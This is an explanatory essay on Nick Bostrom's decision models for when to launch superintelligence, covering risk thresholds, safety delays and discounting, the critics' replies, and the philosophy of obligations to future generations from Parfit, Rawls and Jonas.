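Whether and when superintelligence should be built, for the sake of people alive today, depends partly on how much they dislike risk and how much they value years far in the future. It also depends on how much better life would be afterward and whether developers will soon be able to build it more safely. Bostrom's models add these considerations one at a time.

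### Where the 97% comes from

In Bostrom's simplest model, people either launch superintelligence now or never do. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left, since people worldwide live to about 73 and the median age is a little over 30. Bostrom assumes that with it, medicine would keep everyone's risk of dying at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. About 0.07% of such people die each year, mostly from external causes such as accidents. At that constant risk, people would live about another 1,400 years on average (1 divided by 0.0007).

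If a launch has a probability x of killing everyone at once, it gives the average person (1 − x) × 1,400 expected years. This is more than 40 years as long as x is below about 97%.

The general version also takes account of how good the years are. Launching raises quality-adjusted life expectancy, which weights each year by the person's condition in it, if

x < 1 − (q0 × m1) / (q1 × m0)

where:

- m0 is the yearly death rate without superintelligence, here 1/40;
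- m1 is the yearly death rate after a successful launch, here 1/1,400;
- q0 is the quality of a year of life now;
- q1 is the quality of a year of life after a successful launch.

Suppose superintelligence cured some diseases but did not affect aging, so that the average person had 60 years left instead of 40 (m1 = 1/60). If life were no better than before, the limit on the risk would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. The limit would be 67% if life were twice as good and 93% if it were ten times as good. With 1,400 years left, doubling the quality of life only raises the limit from 97.1% to 98.6%. The 97% figure therefore depends mainly on the belief that superintelligence would stop people from aging.

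The model allows for only two outcomes, a long healthy life or immediate death. Bostrom points out that a misaligned superintelligence, meaning one whose aims conflict with people's, might leave some people alive, which would make a higher chance of misalignment tolerable. But a LessWrong reader raised the possibility that the people who control the AI might keep everyone else in permanent servitude. If there were a 5% chance of living 1,400 years so miserable that each one cancels out a good year, the highest acceptable risk of death would fall from 97% to 87%.

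### Waiting for a safer launch

People could put off superintelligence until researchers make it safer, much as a patient can put off an operation until surgeons get better at it. In Bostrom's next model, each year the risk of catastrophe falls by a fixed fraction and about one person in forty dies from ordinary causes.

Suppose the risk is 20% today and falls by a tenth each year. After a year's wait it is 18%, so anyone still alive has a two-point better chance of surviving the launch. But 2.5% of people die during that year, and four-fifths of them would have survived an immediate launch, so waiting also loses two points. The gain and the loss are almost equal, and the best delay is only eight months. If the risk starts at 5%, a year of safety work removes only half a point, much less than the loss, so it is best to launch at once. If it starts at 50%, the first year removes five points,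 and the best delay is 9.4 years.

Bostrom's formula for the best date amounts to a rule. People should launch when the risk has fallen to

(m0 − m1) / (m0 + r)

where r is the rate of safety progress, about 0.105 if the risk falls by 10% a year. At that rate they should launch when the risk reaches 18.6%.

The recommended delay is longest when safety improves fairly slowly. According to Bostrom's tables, if the risk is 50% today and falls by 90% a year, people should wait 1.7 years, because the safety work is soon done. If it falls by 50% a year, they should wait 3.9 years. If it falls by only 1% a year, they should launch immediately, because many of them would die before the risk changed much. If safety never improves, launching at once is the best choice in his model even at a risk of 95%.

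The comparison with heart surgery makes a launch seem more urgent than it is for most people, who have far more time left than the heart patient. Under the rule, a patient with six months to live should accept any risk below 95% for an operation that offers the same 1,400 years and becomes 10% safer each year. The average person, who has 40 years left, should wait until the risk is below 19%.

One reader worried that people who followed Bostrom's model would wait forever. If the recommended wait is three years now, it might still be three years next year. This doesn't happen in the model, because by next year the risk is lower and the recommended wait is a year shorter. But Bostrom does see how real people might keep postponing a launch. If the people in charge are never very old or very ill, each new group may have its own reasons to wait.

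### Distant years, better years and reluctance to gamble

The table shows the best delay when the risk falls by 10% a year. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it and adds another.

| What the model takes into account | Risk today 5% | Risk today 20% | Risk today 50% | Risk today 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| A 3% discount rate | Launch now | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
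| Life twice as good after a launch | Launch now | Launch now | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Extra years worth less to people who have many | Launch now | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

A 3% discount rate means that each year counts about 3% less than the one before it. Bostrom includes it because some people care less about the distant future, even apart from the chance that they won't live to see it, which the model counts separately. At this rate, 1,400 more years are worth about as much as 33 undiscounted ones, and 40 more years about as much as 18. A successful launch then less than doubles the value of a person's future, instead of multiplying it by 35. In the choice between launching now and never, the highest risk worth taking drops from 97% to 44%. People who say that a 97% risk would be worth taking are therefore assuming that people today care as much about a year of life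 in the thirty-second century as about next year.

If life would be much better after a launch, discounting can favor an earlier date, because impatient people don't want to wait for the improvement. When the risk is 50% and falls by a tenth each year, raising the discount rate from 1.5% to 5% lengthens the best delay from 10.4 years to 12.5 if life stays as good as it is now. If life becomes twice as good, the same increase shortens the best delay from 7.7 years to 5.7.

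But with a 3% discount rate and the same rate of safety progress, people should still wait if the risk from launching is above 34%, however good life would be afterward, because waiting makes them more likely to reach that life.

The last row of the table covers people who value extra years less the more they already have. Bostrom's estimate of this effect, taken from health economics studies, makes twice as many years worth about 1.7 times as much. Someone like this with 40 years left would risk them on a coin flip only if heads gave at least 102 years. These people wait somewhat longer than those in the row above, but they still aren't very cautious. If the risk is 50% today, they wait 8.4 years and then launch with about a 21% chance of killing everyone. If researchers could halve the risk every year, these people would wait until it fell to about 4%.

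### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

In the models so far, safety research advances at a steady pace. But Bostrom expects it to go fastest once researchers can examine the finished system before its launch, partly because the system can help with their work.

In his scenarios, the risk falls at an annual rate of 70% for the first 0.3 years after the system is ready, and by 25% over the next year. It then falls by 5% or 10% a year for five years, and by 2% a year after that. The risk would therefore fall by roughly half in the first 16 months. At 5% a year, the remaining risk would fall by less than a quarter over the next five years.

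The best pauses in Bostrom's model are correspondingly short. Suppose the system will be ready in five years and the risk falls by 5% a year until then. If launching today would carry a 20% risk, the best pause is about nine months once the system is ready. If the risk today is 50%, the best pause is 16 months, and if it is 95%, five years.

People who could have the system ready sooner should often do so. If the risk is 50% in the same scenario, the best plan is to skip the five years and then pause for 16 months once the system is ready. If the risk is 95%, they shouldn't hurry at all. Bostrom describes speeding up and then pausing as "swift to harbor, slow to berth." A captain can sail fast across open water but must slow down near the dock, where a mistake does the most damage and the captain can see what needs adjusting.

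This advice depends on the assumed burst of safety progress once the system is built. If researchers learned no faster from the finished system than from its predecessors, or couldn't study it safely, they would have much less reason to hurry toward it. They also need enough time to pause. Bostrom thinks the most attractive pause is one in which the leading developer uses up its lead over its rivals, but he acknowledges that any lead is now only a few months. If every developer rushes to build the system, none of them may feel able to slow down before deploying it.

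Dangers that people face while they wait also shorten the best pause. AI that falls just short of superintelligence could help people make biological weapons, or set off a major war. If a superintelligent system were ready now and carried a 20% risk, doubling the ordinary death rate would cut the best pause from 16 months to less than seven.

Better medicine would justify a longer wait. If death rates had already fallen to the level that superintelligence promises, someone facing an 80% risk should wait 18 years instead of 6.3. A reader complained that Bostrom never estimates how likely medicine is to slow aging in the next few decades without superintelligence. This is a serious gap, because the case for haste is weaker if there is another way to save the same people. Bostrom agreed with another reader that progress in longevity medicine would make it reasonable to wait longer. Someone who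 wants both long lives and caution about AI therefore has a reason to fund research on aging.

In Bostrom's last model, developers don't know how dangerous their system is. The risk could be any of seven values from 1% to 99%, all equally likely. The developers test the system each time they have cut the risk by another fifth, and its chance of failing a test equals its current risk. If we ignore the improvement between tests, a system with an 80% risk has less than a 1% chance of passing three in a row. A system with a 20% risk has a 51% chance, and one with a 10% risk has a 73% chance. Passing three tests would therefore rule out the worst systems but would not show that a system was safe.

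Tests can lengthen or shorten a pause. In one scenario, they lengthen the average pause from 3.9 years to about five and lower the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. In another, they shorten the pause from 6.3 years to 4.2, but the risk at launch rises from 15.4% to 16.9% because developers launch sooner when a system passes. Bostrom concludes that people should decide in advance how to respond to test results instead of fixing a launch date. He adds that tests are useful only if the people in charge are willing and able to act on them.

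### Priority for the worse off

The average person has 40 years left, but some people have far more and others far fewer. Suppose an old woman can expect to live eight more years and a young man 60. Suppose also that the risk from launching AI is 50% now and falls by a tenth of its value each year. By Bostrom's rule, without discounting, she should want a launch now, while he should want to wait nearly 13 years, by which time about four in five people in her position would be dead.

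Prioritarianism is the view that a benefit matters more if it goes to someone who is worse off. Bostrom argues that it favors launching earlier, because old and sick people can't wait for the odds to improve, and people whose lives are hard have less to lose and more to gain. He applies this to poor countries too, pointing out that people there have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, even though their populations are younger.

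Old people have fewer years ahead of them than young people but have already had more, so it isn't obvious that they are worse off. Bostrom rejects the idea that having lived longer weakens a person's claim to a longer life. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old with a genetic condition that will kill each of them at 30, and a single dose of a therapy that would let one of them live to 50. It seems implausible that the 10-year-old has a stronger claim to the dose just because he has lived for less time. Bostrom finds it more plausible to compare the total length of their lives, which makes their claims equal because both would otherwise die at 30. In rich countries, this comparison would usually favor older people, because children can expect to live longer thanks to decades of medical progress.

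On what Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, someone who reaches about 70 has had a full life and gains little from living much longer. He accepts that this view would justify a significantly later launch, because most of the extra years would be worth little and an early launch would risk the years that matter most to young people. But he argues that old age is unattractive mainly because of illness, loneliness and lost abilities, and he expects superintelligence to restore people's health and youth.

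He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life in exchange for excellent health. This is good evidence that many old people value their remaining time highly. It doesn't show that they would want an early launch, since people so reluctant to give up time might also be reluctant to risk losing all of it.

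Bostrom decides who is worse off by asking how people would fare without superintelligence. A prioritarian could instead look at how people's lives actually turn out. A five-year-old who died in a launch that killed everyone would have had a much worse life than someone who died at 80 during a pause. Preventing the child's death would take priority, which is a reason to wait when the risk is high.

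### Jones's model of growth and extinction

In Bostrom's models the main benefit of superintelligence is a longer life. The economist Charles Jones asked in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024) how much risk would be worth taking for higher incomes. In his model, a planner who wants to maximize people's total well-being chooses how many years to use AI before giving it up. Using AI speeds up economic growth, but each year of use brings the same chance of human extinction. Unlike in most of Bostrom's models, waiting doesn't make the AI safer.

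In Jones's main example, AI raises people's consumption of goods and services by 10% a year but carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction. People value a year of life at six times their yearly consumption. Another year of AI therefore gives them an extra 10% of a year's consumption and a 1% chance of losing something worth 600% of it, which is an expected loss of 6%. The gain is larger than the expected loss, so the planner goes ahead.

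As people get richer, extra goods matter less to them, so they would give up more consumption for a year of life. Once a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, the expected loss is also 10% and the planner stops. How long this takes depends on how fast extra consumption loses its value.

If a dollar is worth half as much to a person who consumes twice as much, the planner uses the AI for 40 years, until people are about 55 times richer. The chance of extinction during that time is about 33%. If a dollar is worth only a quarter as much to that person, the planner stops after four or five years, when people are 57% richer and have taken a risk of about 4%. Economists commonly use both assumptions. The amount of risk that is reasonable in Jones's model therefore depends on how much people would enjoy being very rich, which has to be estimated separately. If the yearly risk were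 2%, however, the expected loss would be 12% from the start, and the planner would never use the AI under either assumption.

Jones also considered AI that lowers death rates, and Bostrom notes that the planner would then tolerate much more risk. Extra years of life lose value more slowly than extra goods do. Someone with plenty to eat has little use for 35 times as much food but might be glad to live 35 times as long. So an accelerationist who expects AI to bring mainly economic growth can't rely on Bostrom's 97%.

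### Killing most people so that the rest live longer

In a footnote, Bostrom writes that the risk in his models can also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies when superintelligence is launched. A reader of the paper pointed out that the simplest model therefore rates a launch with a 97% chance of killing everyone the same as one that is certain to kill 97% of people. If survivors live for 1,400 years, the expected average is 42 years per person in both cases. The model recommends both over an average of 40 years without superintelligence, but most people would think the second plan monstrous.

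The reader added that the gamble is worse for anyone who cares even slightly about future generations, because the survivors of the second plan could have children, while the gamble would probably leave nobody alive.

Bostrom replied that he never meant to call a 97% risk acceptable. The simplest model shows only that launching would raise life expectancy, and his later models include some of what it leaves out. He also thought that killing people by lottery might be morally different from allowing technology to progress, even if the results were the same. And a lottery that gave everyone an equal chance would still lead to very unequal outcomes, and some people object to such inequality in itself.

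The reader answered that launching at a high risk can also be the best choice under the later models. For example, if the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, the best time to launch under the model without discounting is when the risk is still 32%.

Bostrom is right that two actions with the same results can differ morally, but this also limits what his models can show. They count years of life and the quality of those years, without distinguishing between people who die of old age and people killed by a developer's AI. Anyone who thinks this distinction matters can use it to argue against an early launch as well as against the lottery.

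### What people want besides more years

The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit objected that the models leave out some of people's wishes. People may want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and they may want to live in a world they understand. He also thought that in Bostrom's version of the surgery, a planner decides when to operate without considering the patient's wishes.

Bostrom answered that concern for family could also favor an earlier launch. A grandmother might accept a later one for her grandchildren's sake, but they might want an earlier one for hers. He said that the wish for the world not to end belonged in a separate study of how to minimize existential risk, which he had put off and might never do. He thought AI could help people understand the world, and noted that they already rely on many devices they don't understand. He also said that anyone can study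 the trade-offs of an operation to help a patient decide, without taking the decision away from the patient.

Haggstrom, a Swedish mathematician, doubts that people would accept anything like the risks in these models. He imagines asking an average person what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 would be worth taking in order to live to 1,000. He thinks the person would most likely dismiss the question rudely rather than accept even a 1% chance. A defender of the models could say that people are confused about what they want, and that the models describe their true interests better than they can. Haggstrom calls this paternalism, and he is unwilling to accept it when pursuing longer lives carries a 95% chance that everyone dies. He also faults Bostrom for never discussing consent.

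He didn't ask anyone, so his prediction isn't evidence. A first reaction to a strange question may change once people have thought about it. But Bostrom didn't ask people about superintelligence either. His estimate of how much people value extra years comes from studies of ordinary health decisions, in which nobody was choosing between 40 years and 1,400, or risking everyone else's lives.

### Using the paper as policy advice

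Bostrom writes that his analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions". His reasons include that a badly designed pause could backfire in many ways and that nobody controls the launch date. Kulveit predicted that people would ignore this caveat, quote "swift to harbor" and the surgery comparison as support for going faster, and, when challenged, retreat to the claim that the calculation is technically correct. Bostrom admitted that this was plausible. He said that people had misused much of his other work too, and that he had no particular talent for staying "on message".

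Haggstrom calls Bostrom's decision to set future people aside "a kind of deniability clause", because it would let Bostrom disown any reckless policy as merely the result of a calculation. Haggstrom thinks researchers are responsible for what they choose to publish first, especially if a catastrophe might come before they publish the rest. Bostrom can fairly reply that philosophers often work out what a view implies without endorsing it. But he doesn't always limit himself to that in the paper. In the PDF he calls it "clear" that people's life expectancy is higher if superintelligence comes reasonably soon, though in the forum version he calls this only "plausible". In both versions he states without qualification that surgery is the right comparison.

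Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, harshly criticized the decision to count only people alive now. He compared it to advising someone who wants to stay alive and doesn't mind killing others to do so. He argued that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have staked everything on tiny chances of immortality and probably driven humanity extinct. The simplest model does imply that any generation with 40 years left to live should have accepted a plan that offered a 3% chance of 1,400 years of life and otherwise killed everyone.

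Another reader doubted that most people care much about distant generations. Birth rates are falling, and people keep burning fossil fuels despite decades of warnings. The reader also cited a survey in which most people did not consider human extinction uniquely bad. In the same research, however, more people considered it uniquely bad when the researchers asked them to think about the long-term consequences.

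Bostrom added that governments spend far less on preventing climate change and storing nuclear waste than on their present citizens. Habryka accepted that people care less about future generations but said this was very different from not caring at all. He was confident that almost any politician would call it a catastrophe if everyone became infertile but lived happily until they died, though this would not count as a loss in a model that includes only the welfare of people now alive.

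Bostrom told his critics that he wouldn't defend this way of counting as correct overall. He suggested that it might deserve a place in a "moral parliament", a method of making decisions by weighting several ethical theories by how plausible they are, but he didn't say how much weight it should get.

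## What can be owed to people who do not yet exist

Bostrom counts only people alive now, and his critics want him to count those who might live later. Both sides of the AI debate appeal to such people when they speak of "obligations to future generations". The phrase can refer to three different duties:

- a duty not to harm people who will exist whichever policy governments choose;
- a duty to leave later people better off, for instance with cures and wealth;
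- a duty to make sure that there are later people at all.

Someone can accept one of these duties and reject the others. A couple who never want children may still think they owe clean rivers to their neighbors' grandchildren. An accelerationist who says that slow growth would leave our descendants poor relies on the duty to leave them better off. A skeptic who calls extinction far worse than eight billion deaths, because nobody would come afterward, relies on the duty to ensure that people exist. The forum post *The standard case for delaying AI appears to rest on non-utilitarian assumptions* describes the usual argument for delay in these terms, saying that the harm to people alive now is negligible compared with the loss of all future generations.

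### How a policy changes who is born

A person can harm someone who does not exist yet. The British philosopher Derek Parfit writes in *Energy Policy and the Further Future* that if he leaves a man-trap on his land and it maims a five-year-old ten years later, he is to blame, although the child did not exist when he left it.

National policies are harder to judge, because they affect when people meet and when they have children. Each person grew from one particular egg and sperm, so if her parents had conceived a month later, they would have had a different child. Parfit points out that the British miners' strike of 1974 changed the timing of thousands of conceptions by making television close down an hour early. He asks how many people could truly say that they would have been born even if nobody had invented railways.

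Advanced AI would probably disrupt people's lives at least as much as railways did, so the pace of its development would probably affect who is born. Suppose a country must choose between developing AI quickly and developing it slowly. If it goes fast, people are richer for a century, but they come to depend on AI systems that nobody fully understands. In 2190 the systems fail, thousands of people die, and a woman called Lena loses her sight. Her great-grandparents met at a company that would never have existed if the country had gone slowly. In that case Lena would never have been born, and other people would have been alive in 2190, with their sight. As long as her life is worth living, she can't say that the fast path made her worse off. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. The choice seems wrong because of what happens to later people, even though it makes none of them worse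 off.

The same reasoning applies to people whom delay would supposedly hurt. Suppose the country goes slowly, and Tomas, born in 2090, dies of a cancer that faster research would have cured. He wouldn't have existed if the country had moved faster, so he is not a victim of delay in the ordinary sense either. The people who could be made worse off are mostly those already alive and children conceived before the policy has changed much. That period may be short, because even a split-second difference in the timing of conception would probably produce a different child, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem*.

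If the government's choice is wrong, the reason must differ from the one for blaming the drunk driver in Parfit's example. The driver's victim loses a leg, and a year later the injury keeps him out of a war in which he would have died. The driver is still to blame because he couldn't have known that the crash would save a life. But a government that understands the non-identity problem knows in advance that its choice will be worse for nobody in the distant future.

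### Impersonal principles, rights and accepting the conclusion

Parfit thought the reason was impersonal. He proposed that it is bad if the people who live are worse off than the people who might have lived instead. On this principle, Lena's generation counts against the fast path because the slow path would have produced people with better lives. He was inclined to think this objection is as strong as it would be if the same people lived either way. This is his No Difference View, on which, as *Infinite utility* (2021) puts it, we should reason as if our acts did not affect who exists.

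Derek Parfit used two medical programs to support his No-Difference View, which holds that a bad outcome matters just as much when the choice also changes who is born. One program would treat 1,000 pregnant women a year so that their children are born without a certain disability. The other would advise 1,000 women to wait two months before conceiving, so that they have different children without the disability. Parfit judged the programs equally worthwhile. Anyone who agrees can still say, as shorthand, that an AI policy "harms future generations", even if the policy also changes who is born.

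But Parfit's principle covers only choices in which the same number of people would live either way, and AI would probably change the number. Suppose the fast path leads to the 50 billion people Andreessen hopes for, each with a life worth 17 units of welfare, and the slow path leads to 8 billion people with lives worth 100 each. Ranking outcomes by total welfare favors the fast path, by 850 billion units to 800 billion, although everyone on it is much worse off. It also implies that a large enough population whose lives are barely worth living is better than a smaller one that flourishes, which Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. Ranking by average welfare favors the slow path here, but it also implies that a couple shouldn't have a very happy child if everyone else is happier still. Anyone arguing from impersonal value therefore has to specify which impersonal view they are using, because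 the choice can determine whether the argument supports speeding up or slowing down.

Other philosophers appeal to rights. In an example by Gregory Kavka, a couple accept $50,000 to conceive a child and hand it over as a slave. The child has a life worth living and would not have existed without the contract, but the couple still seem to violate its right not to be a slave. James Woodward gives the similar case of an airline agent who refuses to sell a man a ticket because of his race. The plane crashes, so the refusal saves the man's life, but the agent still wronged him.

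A rights-based account supports some arguments about AI much more than others. If a small group used AI to rule everyone else permanently, people born under its rule could say that the developers had helped to violate their right to liberty. They could not complain merely that other people would have been richer. For the same reason, someone born later has no obvious right to have been born into a world with better medicine. The account also can't explain what is wrong with extinction beyond the killing of those alive at the time, because nobody would exist afterward whose rights it had violated.

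Parfit objected that a person who is glad to be alive may in effect waive the right not to be born a slave. Appealing to rights may also count too many acts as wrong. If slaves with no hope of escape decide to have a child, the child's right is violated, but it seems harsh to say that the parents did wrong. One reply is that the couple in Kavka's example exploit their child for money, while the enslaved parents exploit nobody. By that reasoning, people who build an AI dictatorship for their own profit wrong those born under it, but subjects who go on having children do not.

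A few philosophers accept that such choices are not wrong. David Boonin thinks people resist this view because a low quality of life usually means that somebody has made someone worse off, and they react the same way to unusual cases in which nobody has. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that people who have the distinction clearly in mind still think it wrong to ruin the distant future for a small gain now. If Boonin is right, distant generations whose existence depends on AI policy no longer count in the argument, and a government should weigh the choice much as Bostrom does in his models. Parfit admitted that if he thought the point about identity mattered morally, he would be tempted to suppress it, so that people would keep caring about the remote effects of what they do.

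M. A. Roberts, who wrote the encyclopedia's entry, thinks Lena may have a complaint after all. Before the government chose, nobody could have predicted who would meet whom, so Lena's chance of existing was tiny on either path. The slow path would not have noticeably lowered that chance, and if she had existed on it, she would have kept her sight. So her prospects, judged in advance, were better on the slow path. Other philosophers have criticized this argument, but if it works, Tomas can use it too, and both sides can still speak of future victims.

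### Miserable lives and happy ones

None of this shows that anyone must ensure that later people exist. Most people think it would be wrong to have a child whose life would be nothing but agony, but few think a couple does wrong by not having a child who would be happy. McMahan named this pair of judgments the asymmetry. The philosopher Jan Narveson expressed the second judgment by saying that we favor "making people happy" but are neutral about "making happy people".

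If the asymmetry is correct, no one is wronged by never coming to exist. A skeptic then can't count the happy descendants whom extinction would prevent, and must argue from the deaths of people alive at the time. Likewise, an accelerationist can't say that slower growth wrongs the billions who would have been born into a richer world. But both may count lives that would be worse than never existing, so the asymmetry gives great weight to any future in which AI causes suffering on a large scale.

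It also has a disturbing implication. Suppose 10 billion people will be born in the next century, and 1% of them will have lives worse than nothing. Each of those 100 million miserable lives is a reason for people to stop having children. If the 9.9 billion good lives give no reason to continue, it would be better for everyone to become infertile tomorrow.

Pummer (2024), in *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, tries to avoid such results by distinguishing between a reason's capacity to require an act and its capacity to make an act permissible. Suffering in a new life gives people a reason that can require them not to create it. Happiness in that life can't require them to create it, but it can make creating it permissible despite the suffering. The distinction therefore allows humanity to continue but doesn't establish a duty to do so, so anyone who claims that we must prevent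 extinction for the sake of the unborn needs a further argument.

Critics call the asymmetry inconsistent because it counts misery in a possible life as a reason against creating that life but doesn't count happiness as a reason in favor. Roberts replies that a miserable child suffers a loss in a world where the child exists, while a happy child who is never born "loses" something only in a world without that child. The two sides disagree largely about whether this difference matters. Peter Singer thinks the charge of inconsistency defeats the asymmetry.

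### Discounting future welfare

Even people who accept duties to later generations may think that people in the distant future count for less. Economists usually discount future money because money can earn interest. A dollar invested now at 3% a year could pay for about $369 of damage in 200 years. Discounting welfare itself is disputed. At 3% a year, it would count a life 200 years from now as about 1/369 of a life today.

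At that rate, if everyone in a world as populous as ours died 775 years from now, their deaths would together count for less than one death today. If humanity continued forever at its present size and quality of life, its whole future would count as much as about 33 years at full weight, and more than half of that would come from the next 24 years. Someone who discounts at this rate can still oppose a reckless launch of superintelligence, but mainly for the sake of people now alive and their children.

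The economist Frank Ramsey called such discounting "ethically indefensible" in 1928, and many philosophers agree with him. The date on which someone suffers doesn't seem to make the suffering matter less. In Parfit's man-trap example, a 3% annual rate would make the child's injury count for only three-quarters as much because it happens after ten years. Almost nobody would accept that one death in 1826 mattered as much as 369 deaths in 2026, but the same rate implies it.

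William Nordhaus defends discounting by arguing that economists should use rates that match how people save and invest, instead of imposing a philosopher's view. This is a reasonable way to predict behavior, but people's impatience in their own lives doesn't entitle them to discount the suffering of others.

Another reply is that distant people may never exist. Nicholas Stern's 2006 review of climate economics used a discount rate of 0.1% a year for this reason. At that rate, a life 200 years from now still counts for about 82% as much as one today. This adjusts for probability without treating later lives as less important. A fixed rate works badly for AI, however, because the chance that humanity survives depends partly on the policy being judged.

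Kenneth Arrow defended discounting on the grounds that morality would otherwise require too much sacrifice. Suppose each person today could give up 100 units of welfare so that everyone in each of the next 1,000 generations gains one unit. Without discounting, the total gain is ten times the loss, so people today ought to make the sacrifice. The next generation may face the same choice, and so may every generation after it, so that everyone saves for descendants who never get to enjoy the savings. With a 3% discount rate and generations 25 years apart, all 1,000 gains together count for less than one unit, so the sacrifice is no longer required. Parfit thought we should instead say that nobody has to make such large sacrifices, rather than pretend that later people matter less. A limit on sacrifice also wouldn't excuse harming them.

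### What Rawls thought each generation should save

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls proposed a limit on what each generation owes later ones. He asked what principles people would choose if they did not know their place in society or their generation. In his later version of the argument, they choose the rate of saving they would want all earlier generations to have followed. Rawls called the result the just savings principle. Savings include knowledge, culture and fair institutions as well as machines. Under this principle, poor generations owe less than rich ones, and a society that has secured just institutions need only preserve them.

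Rawls's principle gives little support to the idea that rich countries must race to make their descendants richer, because he thought a just society did not need great wealth and that too much could hinder it. An accelerationist could still use the principle on behalf of countries too poor to sustain schools, courts and hospitals. A skeptic could use it to make a stronger argument if haste would let a few companies or officials take control of institutions that earlier generations built, because the present generation would then be failing to pass on what it received.

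Rawls's principle leaves open whether there has to be a next generation. The people choosing it know that they exist, but not when they live. Parfit objected that this is like assuming one will be a man when choosing rules that disadvantage women. The assumption that the choosers exist excludes the viewpoint of people who might never live, so we can't use the procedure to work out what, if anything, those people would lose through extinction.

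### Jonas's imperative of responsibility

Hans Jonas denied that medical progress is a duty, but he thought that humanity has a duty to continue existing. In *Technology and Responsibility* (1972), he argued that older moral rules, such as loving one's neighbor, deal with people who are alive at the same time, while modern technology also affects people who will live much later. He noted that the unborn have no lobby, and that by the time they can complain, the people responsible will be gone.

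Jonas compared his own rule with Immanuel Kant's, which tells people to act only on principles they could will everyone to follow. Jonas saw no contradiction in willing that the present generation should be happy and humanity then come to an end. So he added an imperative to act so that the effects are "compatible with the permanence of genuine human life". He addressed it to governments more than to individuals.

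This duty avoids the problems of non-identity and the asymmetry because Jonas does not base it on the claims of any possible person. Moral obligations can exist only if there are people to have them, and he thought people must above all ensure that humanity continues. He held that it ought to continue even if unhappiness always outweighed happiness, which anyone who takes the asymmetry seriously will find hard to accept. Jonas admitted that he could ground the duty only in metaphysics, so his argument won't persuade someone who asks whom extinction would wrong.

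In *The Imperative of Responsibility*, published in German in 1979, Jonas added that people acting under uncertainty should give "the prophecy of doom priority over the prophecy of bliss". His two reasons, as Dinneen (2014) explains in *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'*, were that the stakes are enormous and that our power to act has outgrown our power to predict. Jonas also thought people recognize what they value most clearly when they imagine losing it, so they have a duty to picture possible disasters and let themselves be afraid. If the disaster does not happen, he thought it unfair to mock those who warned of it, since they meant to prevent it.

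From this Jonas concluded that nobody may ever gamble with the existence or the essence of humanity. Under Bostrom's models, some AI launches are worth making despite a one-in-five chance of killing everyone, but Jonas would have forbidden them all. He might also have objected to a successful launch if it ended death. He argued that if people stopped dying, they would have to stop having children, and the world would lose those who see it "for the first time and with new eyes". Under the asymmetry, children who are never born have no complaint, but Jonas worried about what humanity would become without them.

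### Whether stagnation is a disaster too

Jonas's rule is to heed bad forecasts over good ones, but accelerationists have bad forecasts too, such as wolajacy's claim that everyone dies if nobody builds superintelligence. A civilization that stopped inventing things might fail to contain a pandemic, run out of resources it had not learned to replace, or slowly dwindle. The rule gives no way to choose between two bad forecasts. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has made a similar objection to strong forms of the precautionary principle, for which Jonas is often said to have laid the foundation. Sunstein argues that every choice carries risks, so a principle that forbids risky choices forbids all of them, including doing nothing.

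Jonas can't dismiss stagnation just because it would be slow. He worried less about sudden nuclear war, which people naturally fear, than about a gradual catastrophe they might not notice in time. He expected it to come from too much production and consumption, but slow decline could also end "genuine human life".

A follower of Jonas can answer that stagnation is usually reversible. If a ten-year pause proves to be a mistake, people can resume building AI, with some losses, but nobody can reverse an extinction. This is a good reason to treat the two dangers differently, and it fits Jonas's concern for permanence. It is a much stronger argument for a pause that people can end than for a permanent ban. If wolajacy is right that investors' enthusiasm would be hard to revive, even a short pause is less reversible than it looks.

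How a government enforces restraint also matters. Jonas called for austerity and speculated that a benign tyranny, or even mass deception, might be necessary to avert ecological disaster. Some readers have called him an authoritarian for this. Dinneen defends him by arguing that these passages are warnings, meant to frighten people into changing willingly before someone forces them to. Even on this charitable reading, a permanent ban on superintelligence carries a similar danger, because a government might have to watch every large computer and its users indefinitely to enforce it. If that surveillance became a permanent despotism, it would threaten the essence of humanity in the name of protecting its existence, and Jonas's own rule would count against it.

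## Whether concern for the far future favors speed or safety

People who value future lives as much as present ones have an enormous amount to gain or lose from AI, but it isn't obvious whether they should favor speed or safety. Bostrom gave the best-known answer in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), more than twenty years before his 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence. He argued that delay loses an almost unimaginable number of possible lives, but that safety still matters far more than speed.

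### What a second of delay loses

Bostrom starts by observing that stars are burning while nobody uses their energy. He estimates that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, contains about ten trillion (10^13) stars. If technology allowed ten billion people to live around each star, the supercluster could support 10^23 people at once. If each of them lived for a century, more than ten trillion possible lives are lost every second the supercluster stays empty.

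His other estimate is for minds that run on computers. He supposes that machines around a star could do 10^42 operations a second, and that simulating a human brain takes 10^17. The supercluster could then support 10^38 minds at once, and he puts the loss at about 10^29 lives per second. Dividing 10^38 by the roughly three billion seconds in a century gives about a third of that, but he says the exact numbers don't matter as long as they are huge.

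Utilitarians think the right act is the one that produces the most well-being. They might conclude that nothing is as important as developing technology faster, since reaching the stars one second sooner would add more lives than any charity could save. Bostrom points out that people who value friendship, character or beauty as well as happiness could reach the same conclusion. They only have to agree that a life counts just as much when there are many others, and that the distant future counts nearly as much as the present.

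### Why safety comes first

But this conclusion overlooks the chance that nobody reaches the stars at all. Suppose that a civilization that got there would last T years and would be about equally valuable in each of them. Arriving d years late loses a fraction d/T of the total value. Lowering the risk of extinction by an amount r adds about a fraction r, because it makes the whole future that much more likely to happen. A delay is worthwhile until the loss equals the gain, so the longest worthwhile delay is

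d = r × T

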